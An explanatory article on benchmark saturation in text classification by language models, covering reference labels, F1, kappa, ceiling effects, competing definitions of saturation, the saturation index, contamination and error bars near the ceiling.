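# Benchmark saturation in text classification by language models, and the use of hard splits

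## Text classification by language models and how it is scored

Text classification is the task of giving each text one label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam, complaint or question, praise or criticism. Until recently, the usual method was to train a separate program for each list of labels, using examples that people had sorted by hand. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do the same job from written instructions. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of texts with the expected labels attached. On many benchmarks, the best models now return the expected label almost every time, so the scores no longer show which model is better, a condition known as saturation.

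*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) introduced ContentBench, a benchmark of short posts about academic papers, and printed the instructions that every model received. The prompt casts the model as a research assistant, then lists five labels with a one-line definition of each. For example, "sarcastic critique" covers posts that use "positive language with an ironic tone to express criticism". The post follows, and the model has to return one label and nothing else. A script repeats this for every post and collects the labels. The prompt is about 295 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one) and the reply about 5. This is called zero-shot classification because the model isn't trained for the task. If the prompt also contains a few labelled examples, it is called few-shot classification.

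Social scientists call a list of labels with definitions a codebook, and they call the work of applying it coding. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026) describes a codebook as a set of measurement rules that defines the categories and the boundaries between them, for both human coders and models. Codebooks for people often run to pages of examples and decision rules, but Haman kept to five lines because a longer prompt costs more for every post. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends phrases such as "assign one label" over "analyse" or "interpret", on the grounds that a prompt people find ambiguous will almost certainly confuse a model.

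By autumn 2026, companies were selling services for questions of this kind. *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one for questions with a bounded set of answers, such as how to classify an input or where to route a request. *Decision Models in Hugging Face* (Gosthipaty and Lysandre, 2026) gives a typical case, in which a support system has to send a customer's message about a double charge to the right team. *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0* (Willison, 2026) lists the price of OpenAI's service as 10 cents per million input tokens, with no charge for output. At that rate, classifying 50,000 posts with a prompt as long as ContentBench's would cost about $1.50.

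Researchers who study society through text use the resulting labels as data. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) treats classification as measurement, in which the labels and any errors in them are carried into a later statistical analysis, often a regression.

Content moderation runs on a much larger scale. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) reported in June that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, was moving more of its human review work to language models by the end of the year. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that some employees told the *Guardian* the systems often miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. Meta answered that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more actual violations. In *Respecting Human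 Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Oversight Board announced research towards guidance for the whole industry.

Language models also grade other models' answers. A judge model receives a rubric and an answer and returns a verdict such as pass or fail, so grading is also a classification task. A poor judge distorts the scores of every model it grades.

All these users have to choose from many models. Haman tested 59 in the low-cost range alone. Over 50,000 posts, a difference of one percentage point between two models comes to 500 labels, so it matters in practice whether a benchmark can detect a difference of that size.

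### Reference labels

Benchmarks score a classifier by comparing its labels with reference labels, which are the labels counted as correct. Reference labels can come from subject experts, several trained coders who settle their disagreements, online crowd workers, or a panel of models. For ContentBench, three strong models labelled each candidate post. A post entered the benchmark only if all three gave it the same label, and Haman then checked every item by hand. Requiring unanimity excludes borderline posts, so ContentBench scores measure performance on fairly clear cases.

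Model panels are cheap to run, but they do not replace other evidence. Haman cites a 2024 theoretical result by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that if a judge is no better than the model it grades, no statistical correction can cut the required number of true labels by more than half.

Researchers in this field have long treated human labels as the truth, but this practice is now disputed. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts per study. The three authors, all PhD students, and 13 models coded the texts independently, using the same codebooks. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The three humans' alpha was 0.87 on whether a text contained negative campaigning, but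 −0.02, slightly worse than chance, on whether a speech used emotive rhetoric.

The models did about as well as the humans, and both did worse on the same tasks. On the seven studies where people agreed more, average agreement among the humans was 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. On the other seven, agreement among the humans fell to 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. When a model disagrees with a human label, the model may be wrong, the label may be wrong, or the text may have more than one defensible reading. Nakamura and colleagues also rewrote one vague codebook with clearer rules, and agreement among the humans rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, so much of the disagreement on that task came from the instructions. Two of the smaller models did worse with the new codebook, which was longer.

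This may not show parity with experts, because the three coders had no training on the tasks and no pilot round. The authors say that a trained team would probably have agreed more. The comparison is between the models and careful readers who had only the codebook. Crowd workers, who coded a smaller selection of the texts, agreed with the three coders less than the models did.

A matching label also doesn't show how the model arrived at it. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* by shuffling the definitions in the codebooks of three political-text datasets, so that the label "march" might be paired with the definition of a rally. A model that followed the definitions would follow the new pairing. Mistral-7B, an open model, did so on about 11% of news reports about protests and returned the original dataset's label on 56%. Further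 training on human-labelled examples strengthened the original pairing in every combination of model and dataset, while adherence to the definitions mostly stayed flat or fell. The main tests used models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, which are small by the standards of 2026, and a human coder might also take a shuffled codebook for a misprint. Still, a high score shows that a model reproduces the reference labels but is weaker evidence that it applies the written rules, which matters to anyone who plans to change those rules.

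### The metrics, on one small example

Suppose a benchmark has 100 posts, each labeled as praise, critique or sarcasm. A confusion matrix shows how many posts have each combination of reference label and model label.

| Reference label | Model: praise | Model: critique | Model: sarcasm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 57 | 2 | 1 | 60 |
| Critique | 2 | 27 | 1 | 30 |
| Sarcasm | 5 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
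| Total | 64 | 30 | 6 | 100 |

The diagonal entry $n_{ii}$ is the number of matches on label $i$. The row total $R_i$ is the number of items with reference label $i$, the column total $C_i$ is the number of items the model gave label $i$, and $N$ is the total number of items.

Agreement is the share of all items on which the two labels are equal:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\sum_i n_{ii}}{N} = \frac{57 + 27 + 4}{100} = 0.88$$

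If the reference labels are true, agreement is the same thing as accuracy.

Recall and precision look at one label at a time. Recall is the share of items with reference label $i$ that the model also labels $i$. Precision is the share of items the model labels $i$ whose reference label really is $i$:

$$\text{recall}_i = \frac{n_{ii}}{R_i} \qquad \text{precision}_i = \frac{n_{ii}}{C_i}$$

For sarcasm, recall is 4/10, or 0.40, because the model missed six of the ten sarcastic posts. Precision is 4/6, or 0.67, because two of the six posts it called sarcastic were sincere. Recall and precision can diverge in practice. Meta's claim that its systems find 10% more actual violations concerns recall. Its claim of 13% fewer mistakes seems closer to precision, since removing a harmless post is a precision error, but the statement does not define a mistake.

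The F1 score combines the pair into one number by taking their harmonic mean, which stays closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average does:

$$F1_i = \frac{2 \times \text{precision}_i \times \text{recall}_i}{\text{precision}_i + \text{recall}_i} = \frac{2\,n_{ii}}{R_i + C_i}$$

| Label | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Critique | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
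| Sarcasm | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over the $K$ labels:

$$\text{macro-}F1 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i F1_i = \frac{0.92 + 0.90 + 0.50}{3} \approx 0.77$$

Macro-F1 is far below the agreement of 0.88 because sarcasm makes up a tenth of the posts but counts for a third of the average. Some researchers, including Mishra and colleagues, instead report weighted F1, which weights each label by its frequency and would be 0.87 here.

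Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for luck. Imagine that the model had used each label exactly as often as it did, but had handed the labels out at random. It would still have matched some of the references. For each label, the chance of such a match is the label's share among the references times its share among the model's answers, and the sum over labels is the expected agreement $p_e$:

$$p_e = \sum_i \frac{R_i}{N} \times \frac{C_i}{N} = 0.60 \times 0.64 + 0.30 \times 0.30 + 0.10 \times 0.06 = 0.48$$

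With $p_o$ for the observed agreement,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.88 - 0.48}{1 - 0.48} \approx 0.77$$

The model's kappa of about 0.77 means that it achieved about 77% of the possible improvement over chance agreement. A program that labeled every one of the same posts "praise" would reach 60% agreement but have a kappa of exactly 0. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, but it works for any number of coders and calculates the chance level from all coders' labels pooled together. For this table, alpha is also 0.77.

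The mix of labels in the test determines which of these numbers is useful. Benchmark builders often divide their items into parts, called splits. A core split covers all the labels in set proportions. A hard split contains items that the builders selected or wrote to be difficult, often to target one label or kind of error.

ContentBench has one of each, with 500 posts apiece, and every post in its hard split has the reference label "sarcastic critique". With only one reference label, most of the metrics are uninformative. Precision for sarcasm is 1 if the model labels any post as sarcastic, because every such label is correct. Kappa is 0 whenever it is defined. If the model calls a share $p$ of the posts sarcastic, observed agreement is $p$ and expected agreement is $1 \times p$, which is also $p$. (At $p = 1$ the formula divides zero by zero.) The metric to report is recall, which equals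 agreement here and which Haman reports.

### Ceilings and floors

A ceiling effect occurs when a test is too easy for the people taking it, so their scores bunch at the top of the scale and hide real differences between them. Psychologists encountered this problem long before language models existed. If half the students in a class get full marks in an exam, the exam can still show that those students know the material well enough to pass, but it can't be used to rank them.

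A ceiling in one part of a test can reverse a ranking. Suppose Ana and Ben take a test in three parts, each out of 10. Ana scores 10, 5 and 5, and Ben scores 7 on all three, so Ben leads by 21 to 20. But Ana got the maximum score on the first part. If that part had included harder questions, with a maximum of 15, Ana might have scored 14 on it and Ben still 7, which would have put Ana ahead by 24 to 21. A benchmark that averages over several tasks or labels can be distorted in the same way.

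The floor effect is the opposite of the ceiling effect. If preschool children take an intelligence test designed for adults, nearly all of them will get the lowest score, even if their abilities differ. In classification, the floor is usually above zero because random guessing gets some answers right, for example 20% with five equally common labels. The floor can be zero on a hard split of sarcastic posts, because a model that takes ironic praise literally will get every post wrong.

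The same test can be too easy for some models and too hard for others. Of the 59 models that Haman tested on the 500 sarcastic posts in ContentBench's hard split, five identified every one and three identified none, so the split cannot rank the models within either group.

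## What it means for a benchmark to be saturated

Researchers disagree about how to tell when a benchmark is saturated. Some compare the models' scores with human scores. Others set a fixed score and count the models above it. A more recent approach is to test whether the differences between the top models' scores are still statistically significant. A benchmark can be saturated by one of these definitions but not by another.

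### Reaching human scores

*Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) uses the traditional definition, under which a dataset is saturated once the best models match human performance "within the margin of error".

*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) gives reasons to treat a benchmark as saturated once models pass human performance. By 2021, models had approached or passed the human scores on all nine tasks in GLUE, a widely used collection of language tests. Nobody can measure the highest score a system could reach on such a test, so a serious estimate of human performance was the nearest substitute. Once models had passed that estimate, there was little reason to expect much more room for improvement. Crowd workers had produced most of the data with limited quality control, so a perfect score might be out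 of reach, and a difference between two models that both scored above the human estimate might mean nothing.

Human scores are hard to measure fairly. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) found flaws in the test data, in the measures and in how people had created the data. Many of these flaws favour the models. The paper concluded that there was no real evidence of superhuman performance, but also no evidence that people were still ahead.

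Humans can also score very low in text classification, as the comparison by Nakamura, Tan and Yean showed. If matching humans were enough for saturation, a question on which three careful readers do no better than chance would count as saturated as soon as a model matched them.

Even a well-measured human score is weak evidence about whether a test can still rank models. Suppose people score 90% on a test of 1,000 items and two models score 92% and 97%. Both models beat the human score, but the second answers 50 more items correctly than the first, far more than chance would explain. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) reject the human-level definition in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* for this reason, and because human baselines are often missing or inconsistent.

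### Counting models above a fixed score

Defining saturation by a fixed score threshold requires no human data. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) counts a benchmark as saturated when more than half of the tested models score above 80%. Intent classification means sorting requests by what the user wants. For example, a voice assistant has to label "Set an alarm for 7am" as a request to set an alarm before it can act. The study tested 41 freely downloadable models, with 135 million to 9 billion parameters, on eight datasets without giving the models any examples. It used all the test items from the three smallest datasets and the first 500 from each of the others.

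The clearest case of saturation was SNIPS, a set of smart-home assistant requests with only seven labels. Of the 41 models, 32 scored above 80% on it, and the best reached 99.8%. Some of the models that scored above 80% are weak at almost everything else. BLOOM-7B, an older model, scored 91.4% on SNIPS but 25% on MASSIVE, a set of voice-assistant requests with 60 labels, and averaged about 20% across the study's groups of datasets. Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, scored 85.2% on SNIPS and also averaged about 20%. Ganesh and colleagues recommend giving SNIPS less weight in future comparisons, and these results support that.

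SNIPS can still rank some models. BLOOM-7B got 42 more of the 500 items wrong than the best model did, a difference much too large to be luck. Validity, meaning whether a test measures the ability its users care about, is at least as much of a problem for SNIPS as ranking. Success with seven broad labels does not carry over to 60 finer ones, and counting the models that score above 80% doesn't reveal this.

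On MASSIVE the threshold makes the opposite error. None of the 41 models reached 80%, and Ganesh and colleagues list the dataset as "highly discriminating" because scores ranged widely, from zero to 71.8%. (The model at zero used all 20 of its allowed output tokens on reasoning before it could answer, but the next lowest scored only 0.6%.) That range comes from the weak models. The top five scored 71.8%, 69.4%, 69.2%, 68.8% and 68.6%. Ganesh and colleagues compared all ten pairs of these five with McNemar's test, which uses only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, and found no significant difference in any pair.

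The reported p-values range from 0.14 to 0.34, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The upper end of that range must be a mistake, since two of the five models differ by a single item, which should give a p-value close to 1. Correcting it would only strengthen the conclusion that the differences are not significant. Someone choosing among the five best models would learn little from these results on MASSIVE, even though the dataset is not saturated under the 80% rule.

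The rule also depends on which models are tested. Ganesh and colleagues tested a ninth dataset, the airline queries in ATIS, with five examples in the prompt, but left it out of their rankings. Fewer than half of the models (17 of 41) scored above 80% on ATIS. If the study had left out eight of the other models, ATIS would have met the definition of saturation with no change to the test. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, likewise concludes that a raw score threshold is not a universal criterion, because the result depends on the group of models, the test protocol and the uncertainty in the scores.

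### Top models that cannot be told apart

Akhtar and colleagues define saturation in terms of discriminative power, a benchmark's ability to reliably distinguish models that differ. A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish the top models and their scores are close to the highest it allows. If the top models are indistinguishable but still score well below that ceiling, Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation.

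The distinction matters because stagnation can end. Akhtar and Reuel's slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example of a plateau that a new kind of model can break. For *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision, and grouped 1,079 curves of the best score over time by shape. About 460 curves looked like steady growth, and 378 rose early and then flattened. The remaining 241 typically had a flat stretch that ended in a sudden jump. During that flat stretch, an observer might well have called the benchmark saturated.

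A flat curve can also mean that researchers lost interest and stopped submitting results, as Ott and colleagues point out. Faulty scoring may also be the cause. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's analysis of the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, which found that many of the tasks that models often failed had tests that rejected correct solutions.

Telling stagnation from saturation requires knowing the highest achievable score, which is often below 100%. If 3% of the reference labels are wrong, a perfect classifier would score about 97%. This limit is called the noise ceiling, and ambiguous texts lower it further.

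MASSIVE shows how hard a benchmark's ceiling can be to locate. Top scores appear to have stagnated at around 70%. For 21 of the 41 models, the most common error was confusing requests to play music with questions about music. Models from many unrelated families made this mistake, so Ganesh and colleagues suspect that the two labels overlap or lack clear definitions. Overlapping labels would lower the ceiling, though probably by far less than 30 points. The study only tested models up to 9 billion parameters, so results from larger models would help locate the ceiling.

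Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives the idea of a ceiling a theoretical form. Let $H(Y)$ be the uncertainty about the correct output $Y$ before anyone has seen the input $X$, and let $I(X;Y)$ be the part of that uncertainty which the input removes. The ceiling is then the ratio

$$\frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}$$

No model of any size can exceed this limit, because the input lacks the necessary information. More context, such as a clearer codebook in classification, can close part of the gap. Another part remains because the right answer depends on the reader, as it may for a post that half of its readers take as a joke.

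Majumdar then looked at real benchmarks, using the saturation index that Akhtar and colleagues developed. On all the mathematics benchmarks where the top models' scores were bunched together, the best score was close to 100%. On Natural Questions and QuAC, two datasets with more ambiguous questions, the top scores were bunched well below 100%. Majumdar takes this as a sign that the benchmarks have different ceilings. But the same pattern would appear if models had merely stalled on the ambiguous datasets, so we can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

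Saturation in this sense is relative to a group of models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) counts a single item as saturated when the three strongest reference models all answer it correctly on the first attempt. Weaker models may still fail it. As the paper raises the requirement from three models to eight, the set of saturated items can only shrink. Similarly, a whole benchmark that doesn't help in choosing between the current leading models can still be used to check whether a small, cheap model is good enough.

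### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues summarize the comparison of top models as a number between 0 and 1, which they calculate from the number of test items $n$, the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best score $s_5$.

The calculation starts from chance variation. Suppose that the test items are a random sample of all the items that the benchmark could have contained, and that a model gets a share $s$ of such items right. Each item adds 1 to the model's count or adds 0, and a quantity of this kind has variance $s(1-s)$. Averaging over $n$ items divides the variance by $n$. The square root is the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured score and the true one:

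$$SE(s) = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

Akhtar and colleagues replace $n$ in this textbook formula with an effective size $n^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\alpha = 1$ the formula is unchanged, and at $\alpha = 0$ the size of the test has no influence. Their default is $\alpha = 0.5$, so a test with 10,000 items counts as if it had 100.

If two scores are independent, their variances add, so the standard error of the difference between the best and the fifth-best model is

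$$SE_{\Delta} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n^{\alpha}}}$$

(In reality both models answer the same items, so their errors overlap. Paired tests such as McNemar's take account of this.) The next step expresses the gap in standard errors, and the last one converts it to the index:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE_{\Delta}} \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

When there is no gap, $R$ is 0 and $S$ is 1. $S$ falls to 0.37 at $R = 1$ and 0.02 at $R = 2$. Akhtar and colleagues divide the scale into five bins: very low (below 0.01), low (up to 0.3), moderate (up to 0.7), high (up to 0.9) and very high.

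Take a test of 500 posts on which the best model matches 498 reference labels (99.6%) and the fifth-best matches 495 (99.0%). The gap is three posts, or 0.006. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the effective size is $\sqrt{500}$, or about 22.4, and

$$SE_{\Delta} = \sqrt{\frac{0.996 \times 0.004 + 0.990 \times 0.010}{22.4}} \approx 0.0249 \qquad R \approx \frac{0.006}{0.0249} \approx 0.24 \qquad S \approx 0.94$$

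At $\alpha = 1$, the denominator under the root is 500, so the standard error falls to 0.0053, $R$ rises to 1.14 and $S$ drops to 0.27. The same three posts can therefore put the test in either the "very high" or the "low" bin, depending on $\alpha$, which has nothing to do with the models.

The table applies the formula to this example and to three real benchmarks. MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, and LiveBench is a mixed test that its makers update regularly so that models are less likely to have trained on its questions.

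| Benchmark | Items | Best score | Gap to fifth (points) | $S$ at $\alpha = 0.5$ | $S$ at $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 500 | 99.6% | 0.6 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 99.2% | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| MASSIVE | 500 | 71.8% | 3.2 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | about 79% | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |

Akhtar and colleagues checked how much such choices matter across the 60 benchmarks they studied. The order of the benchmarks changed little between $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$, with a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order. But only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same bin. The share that stayed was 23.3% between $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0$, and 48.3% when the top three models were used instead of the top five. Akhtar and colleagues stress that most of the moves were to a neighbouring bin and that the order is stable.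 These results support using the index to say that one benchmark is more saturated than another, but give much less support to calling a particular benchmark "highly saturated".

The benchmarks in the study ranged from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and Akhtar and colleagues chose 0.5 to keep the largest ones from getting tiny standard errors and hence very low index values. This choice may understate the precision of large tests, since more items do reduce the noise from item selection. But the wording of the prompt and errors in the reference labels also shift scores, and adding items doesn't remove those effects.

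A further argument for a setting below 1 comes from comparing the first model with the fifth. Five models of exactly equal ability would still get slightly different scores. If their errors were independent, the best of the five would beat the worst by about 1.6 standard errors on average, and a gap of that size gives an $S$ of only 0.07. At $\alpha = 1$, then, a benchmark with five equally good models at the top could easily land in the "low" bin. (Real models tend to miss the same items, which narrows the gap.)

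None of this is a reason to choose 0.5 in particular, and on large tests that setting goes far in the other direction. With 10,000 items, it makes the standard error ten times the ordinary one, so the "high" bin includes gaps of up to six ordinary standard errors.

The bins also fit poorly with the definition. At the usual 95% level, a difference is significant when $R$ exceeds 1.96, which corresponds to an $S$ of about 0.02. The "low" bin covers values of $R$ from about 1.1 to 2.1, so most of that range falls short of significance. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields, is in the low bin but below the significance threshold. In the study's data, 11.4 points separated the first model from the fifth, which gave an $R$ of 1.23 and an $S$ of 0.22. Akhtar and colleagues write that the benchmark keeps strong discriminative power. They are probably right, because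 the ordinary standard error gives an $R$ of about 8.7, but their own criterion for telling two models apart would not support the claim.

A larger problem is that the formula contains no separate estimate of the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score instead, so the best model is always at the ceiling and the second half of their definition always holds. The index measures how close the top models' scores are to each other, and it can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. In the table, the example with a best score of 99.6% and MASSIVE, with 71.8%, have almost the same index. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge the problem and describe LiveBench as a case of stagnation despite its index of 0.99.

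The formula does take the height of the scores into account through $s(1-s)$, but this term lowers the index as scores approach 100%, when it should raise it. The term is largest at 50% and shrinks towards 100%, so a gap of three posts in 500 gives an $S$ of 0.998 when the scores are around 70%, and 0.94 when they are around 99%. To apply the full definition, one has to estimate the ceiling separately, for example by asking experts to recheck the items that all the top models miss.

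### Sixty benchmarks compared

Akhtar and colleagues took most of their 60 benchmarks from the evaluation reports that large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept only text benchmarks with usable leaderboards. Twenty-nine had high or very high saturation, including 14 in the top bin. Every value of $S$ falls as $\alpha$ rises, so using the ordinary standard error could only lower the count of 29. Some of the 29, such as LiveBench, are stagnant and not saturated in the full sense.

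Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. Saturation was high or very high in 42.9% of benchmarks up to two years old and 54.5% of those older than five years. This trend was not statistically significant on its own. Akhtar and colleagues also fitted a regression that combined age with the other properties of each benchmark, in which age and test size had the most consistent effects. They suggest that developers who keep optimising against a fixed test gradually close the gaps between their models. This explanation is plausible, but they acknowledge that the data cannot establish the cause.

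The effect of test size should be interpreted with more caution because it is partly built into the index. If the scores in the 500-post example stayed at 99.6% and 99.0% as the test grew, the index would fall from 0.94 to 0.83 at 5,000 posts and to 0.56 at 50,000, although the models had not changed. Using more items is still good advice because a larger test can detect smaller differences, but the regression isn't independent evidence for that advice.

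Several features that people expect to protect a benchmark from saturation showed no visible benefit. Private test sets, whose makers keep the items or answers secret, were about as saturated as public ones, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If secrecy halved the risk of saturation, we would expect about one of those four to be saturated instead of about two, and no statistical test could detect that difference. Akhtar and colleagues reject the hypothesis that private tests last longer, but four cases are too few to support that conclusion.

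The comparison of answer formats is better supported. The 28 benchmarks with closed formats, such as multiple choice, and the 31 with free-form answers were similar in saturation and age. Text classification always uses a closed format, so it is mildly reassuring that a fixed list of answers does not seem to cause saturation. Multilingual benchmarks looked more resistant to saturation than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

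Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of a similar age. This is the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes to keep a benchmark useful for longer by writing harder items, but Akhtar and colleagues present it only as a suggestion because the groups differed so much in age.

Judging saturation from a leaderboard depends on which scores developers publish. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores on MATH-500 or on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. A developer may drop a test because it no longer separates the best models, but the reason can also be cost or marketing, so a missing score doesn't prove saturation. Missing scores do make leaderboards go out of date. For example, the top five models that Akhtar and colleagues used for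 MATH-500 included o3 and Grok-4, both from 2025.

### Contamination and real mastery

Scores can bunch near the ceiling for reasons other than skill. One is contamination, where the test items, or close copies of them, were in the models' training data. Contamination produces saturation if all the leading models have memorised the answers, but if only one has, it can create a score difference between models of equal ability.

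*Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* tries to separate contaminated items from easy ones. The researchers ran seven strong open models on three multiple-choice datasets and called an item easy if all seven answered it correctly with more than 80% confidence. In ARC, a set of science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, 64.4% of the items were easy. To look for contamination, the researchers showed the models only the answer options. They counted an item as contaminated if all seven models still chose the right option with more than 80% confidence. This happened for 3.5% of the items in ARC, 4.4% in MMLU and none in CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

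As the researchers acknowledge, these figures are probably too low, because the check misses any item that only some of the models have memorised. They do show that every strong model can succeed on an item that has not leaked.

Saturation near the ceiling is good news if the items are clean, the reference labels are sound and the texts resemble those users will have to classify. In that case, several models can do the job, and a researcher with 50,000 posts to label can choose among the leading models by price or speed, or pick one that runs on a local computer so that private texts never leave it. Akhtar and colleagues regard saturation as neutral in itself, and as a sign of progress when it reflects mastery of the task.

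High scores on a benchmark are evidence of mastery only for the task it samples. A model that scores 99% on SNIPS has mastered seven kinds of smart-home request, and BLOOM-7B's score of 25% on MASSIVE is a reason not to assume more. Akhtar and Reuel think the worst case is a saturated benchmark with known flaws, because its high scores create false confidence that a question about the models' abilities is settled. They are especially concerned about rules that name a fixed list of benchmarks, because officials often can't update the list as fast as the benchmarks become outdated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* suggests, among other remedies, that benchmark makers publish separate scores for subgroups of items, because models with the same overall score may differ on one kind of text.

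## Why small differences near the ceiling cannot be trusted

In the earlier example of a 500-post test, the best model matched 498 reference labels and the fifth-best matched 495. This three-post gap may not mean anything, because another sample of 500 posts might have reversed the order, and some of the reference labels might be wrong. Using more items, or harder ones, can help with the sampling problem but not with wrong labels. Selecting items for difficulty can even increase the share of wrong labels, because mislabelled items look difficult.

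### Error bars at the top of the scale

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing the standard error alongside every score. For a model that matches 495 of 500 labels, the ordinary formula from the previous section gives

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.99 \times 0.01}{500}} \approx 0.0044$$

or 0.44 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so here it runs from 98.1% to 99.9%.

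This interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows how the approximation fails on small tests and when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. If a model gets all 500 items right, its standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, even though its true accuracy is still uncertain. With one to three errors, the upper end of the interval lies above 100%.

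In simulations with 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and the problem is much worse near the ceiling. A model with a true accuracy of 99% has a 37% chance of getting all 100 items right, in which case the interval excludes the true accuracy.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. One is the Wilson interval, which contains every true accuracy that would make the observed score unsurprising. With $s$ for the score and $z = 1.96$, its ends are

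$$\frac{s + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{s(1-s)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The other is a Bayesian interval, which starts by assuming that all accuracies are equally likely and then updates on the observed results. For a perfect score on 500 items, the two methods give almost the same lower bound, 99.2% and 99.3%.

| Errors in 500 items | Score | Usual 95% interval | Wilson interval |
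|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% to 100% | 99.2% to 100% |
| 2 | 99.6% | 99.0% to 100.2% | 98.6% to 99.9% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 98.1% to 99.9% | 97.7% to 99.6% |

Miller recommends the usual interval for tests with many items, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works well with thousands. Near the ceiling, though, the number of errors is a better guide to whether the interval works than the number of items. If a model makes three errors on a test of 5,000 items, for example, the interval extends past 100%.

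The usual formula doesn't apply to F1, because F1 is not an average over items. Bowyer and colleagues suggest a Bayesian interval based on the counts in the confusion matrix. For the example in the first section, with ten sarcastic posts and an F1 of 0.50 for sarcasm, their method gives an interval from about 0.23 to 0.73. Ten posts with a given label are far too few to measure F1 for that label, even if the whole test is reasonably large.

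### Why five errors are too few

McNemar's test, which Ganesh and colleagues used on MASSIVE, counts only the discordant items, those that just one of the two models gets right. Let $b$ be the number that the first model gets right and $c$ the number that the second gets right. If the models are equally good, each discordant item is like a coin toss, and the two-sided p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as the observed one:

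$$p = 2\sum_{x=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{x}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

(If $b$ and $c$ are equal, $p$ is 1.)

Suppose one model makes five errors and the other makes none. All five items are discordant and favour the perfect model, so $p = 2 \times (1/2)^5 = 0.0625$, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. No model can therefore significantly outperform one with five errors, whether the test has 500 items or 50,000, because $p$ does not depend on the total number of items. With six errors against none, $p$ is 0.031, which is below the threshold.

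These figures come from the exact version of the test. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compares it with several alternatives, including the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value, and the asymptotic version, which replaces the coin-toss calculation with a bell curve.

| Discordant items | Exact | Mid-p | Asymptotic |
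|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.046 |
| 5 to 0 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.025 |
| 6 to 0 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.014 |

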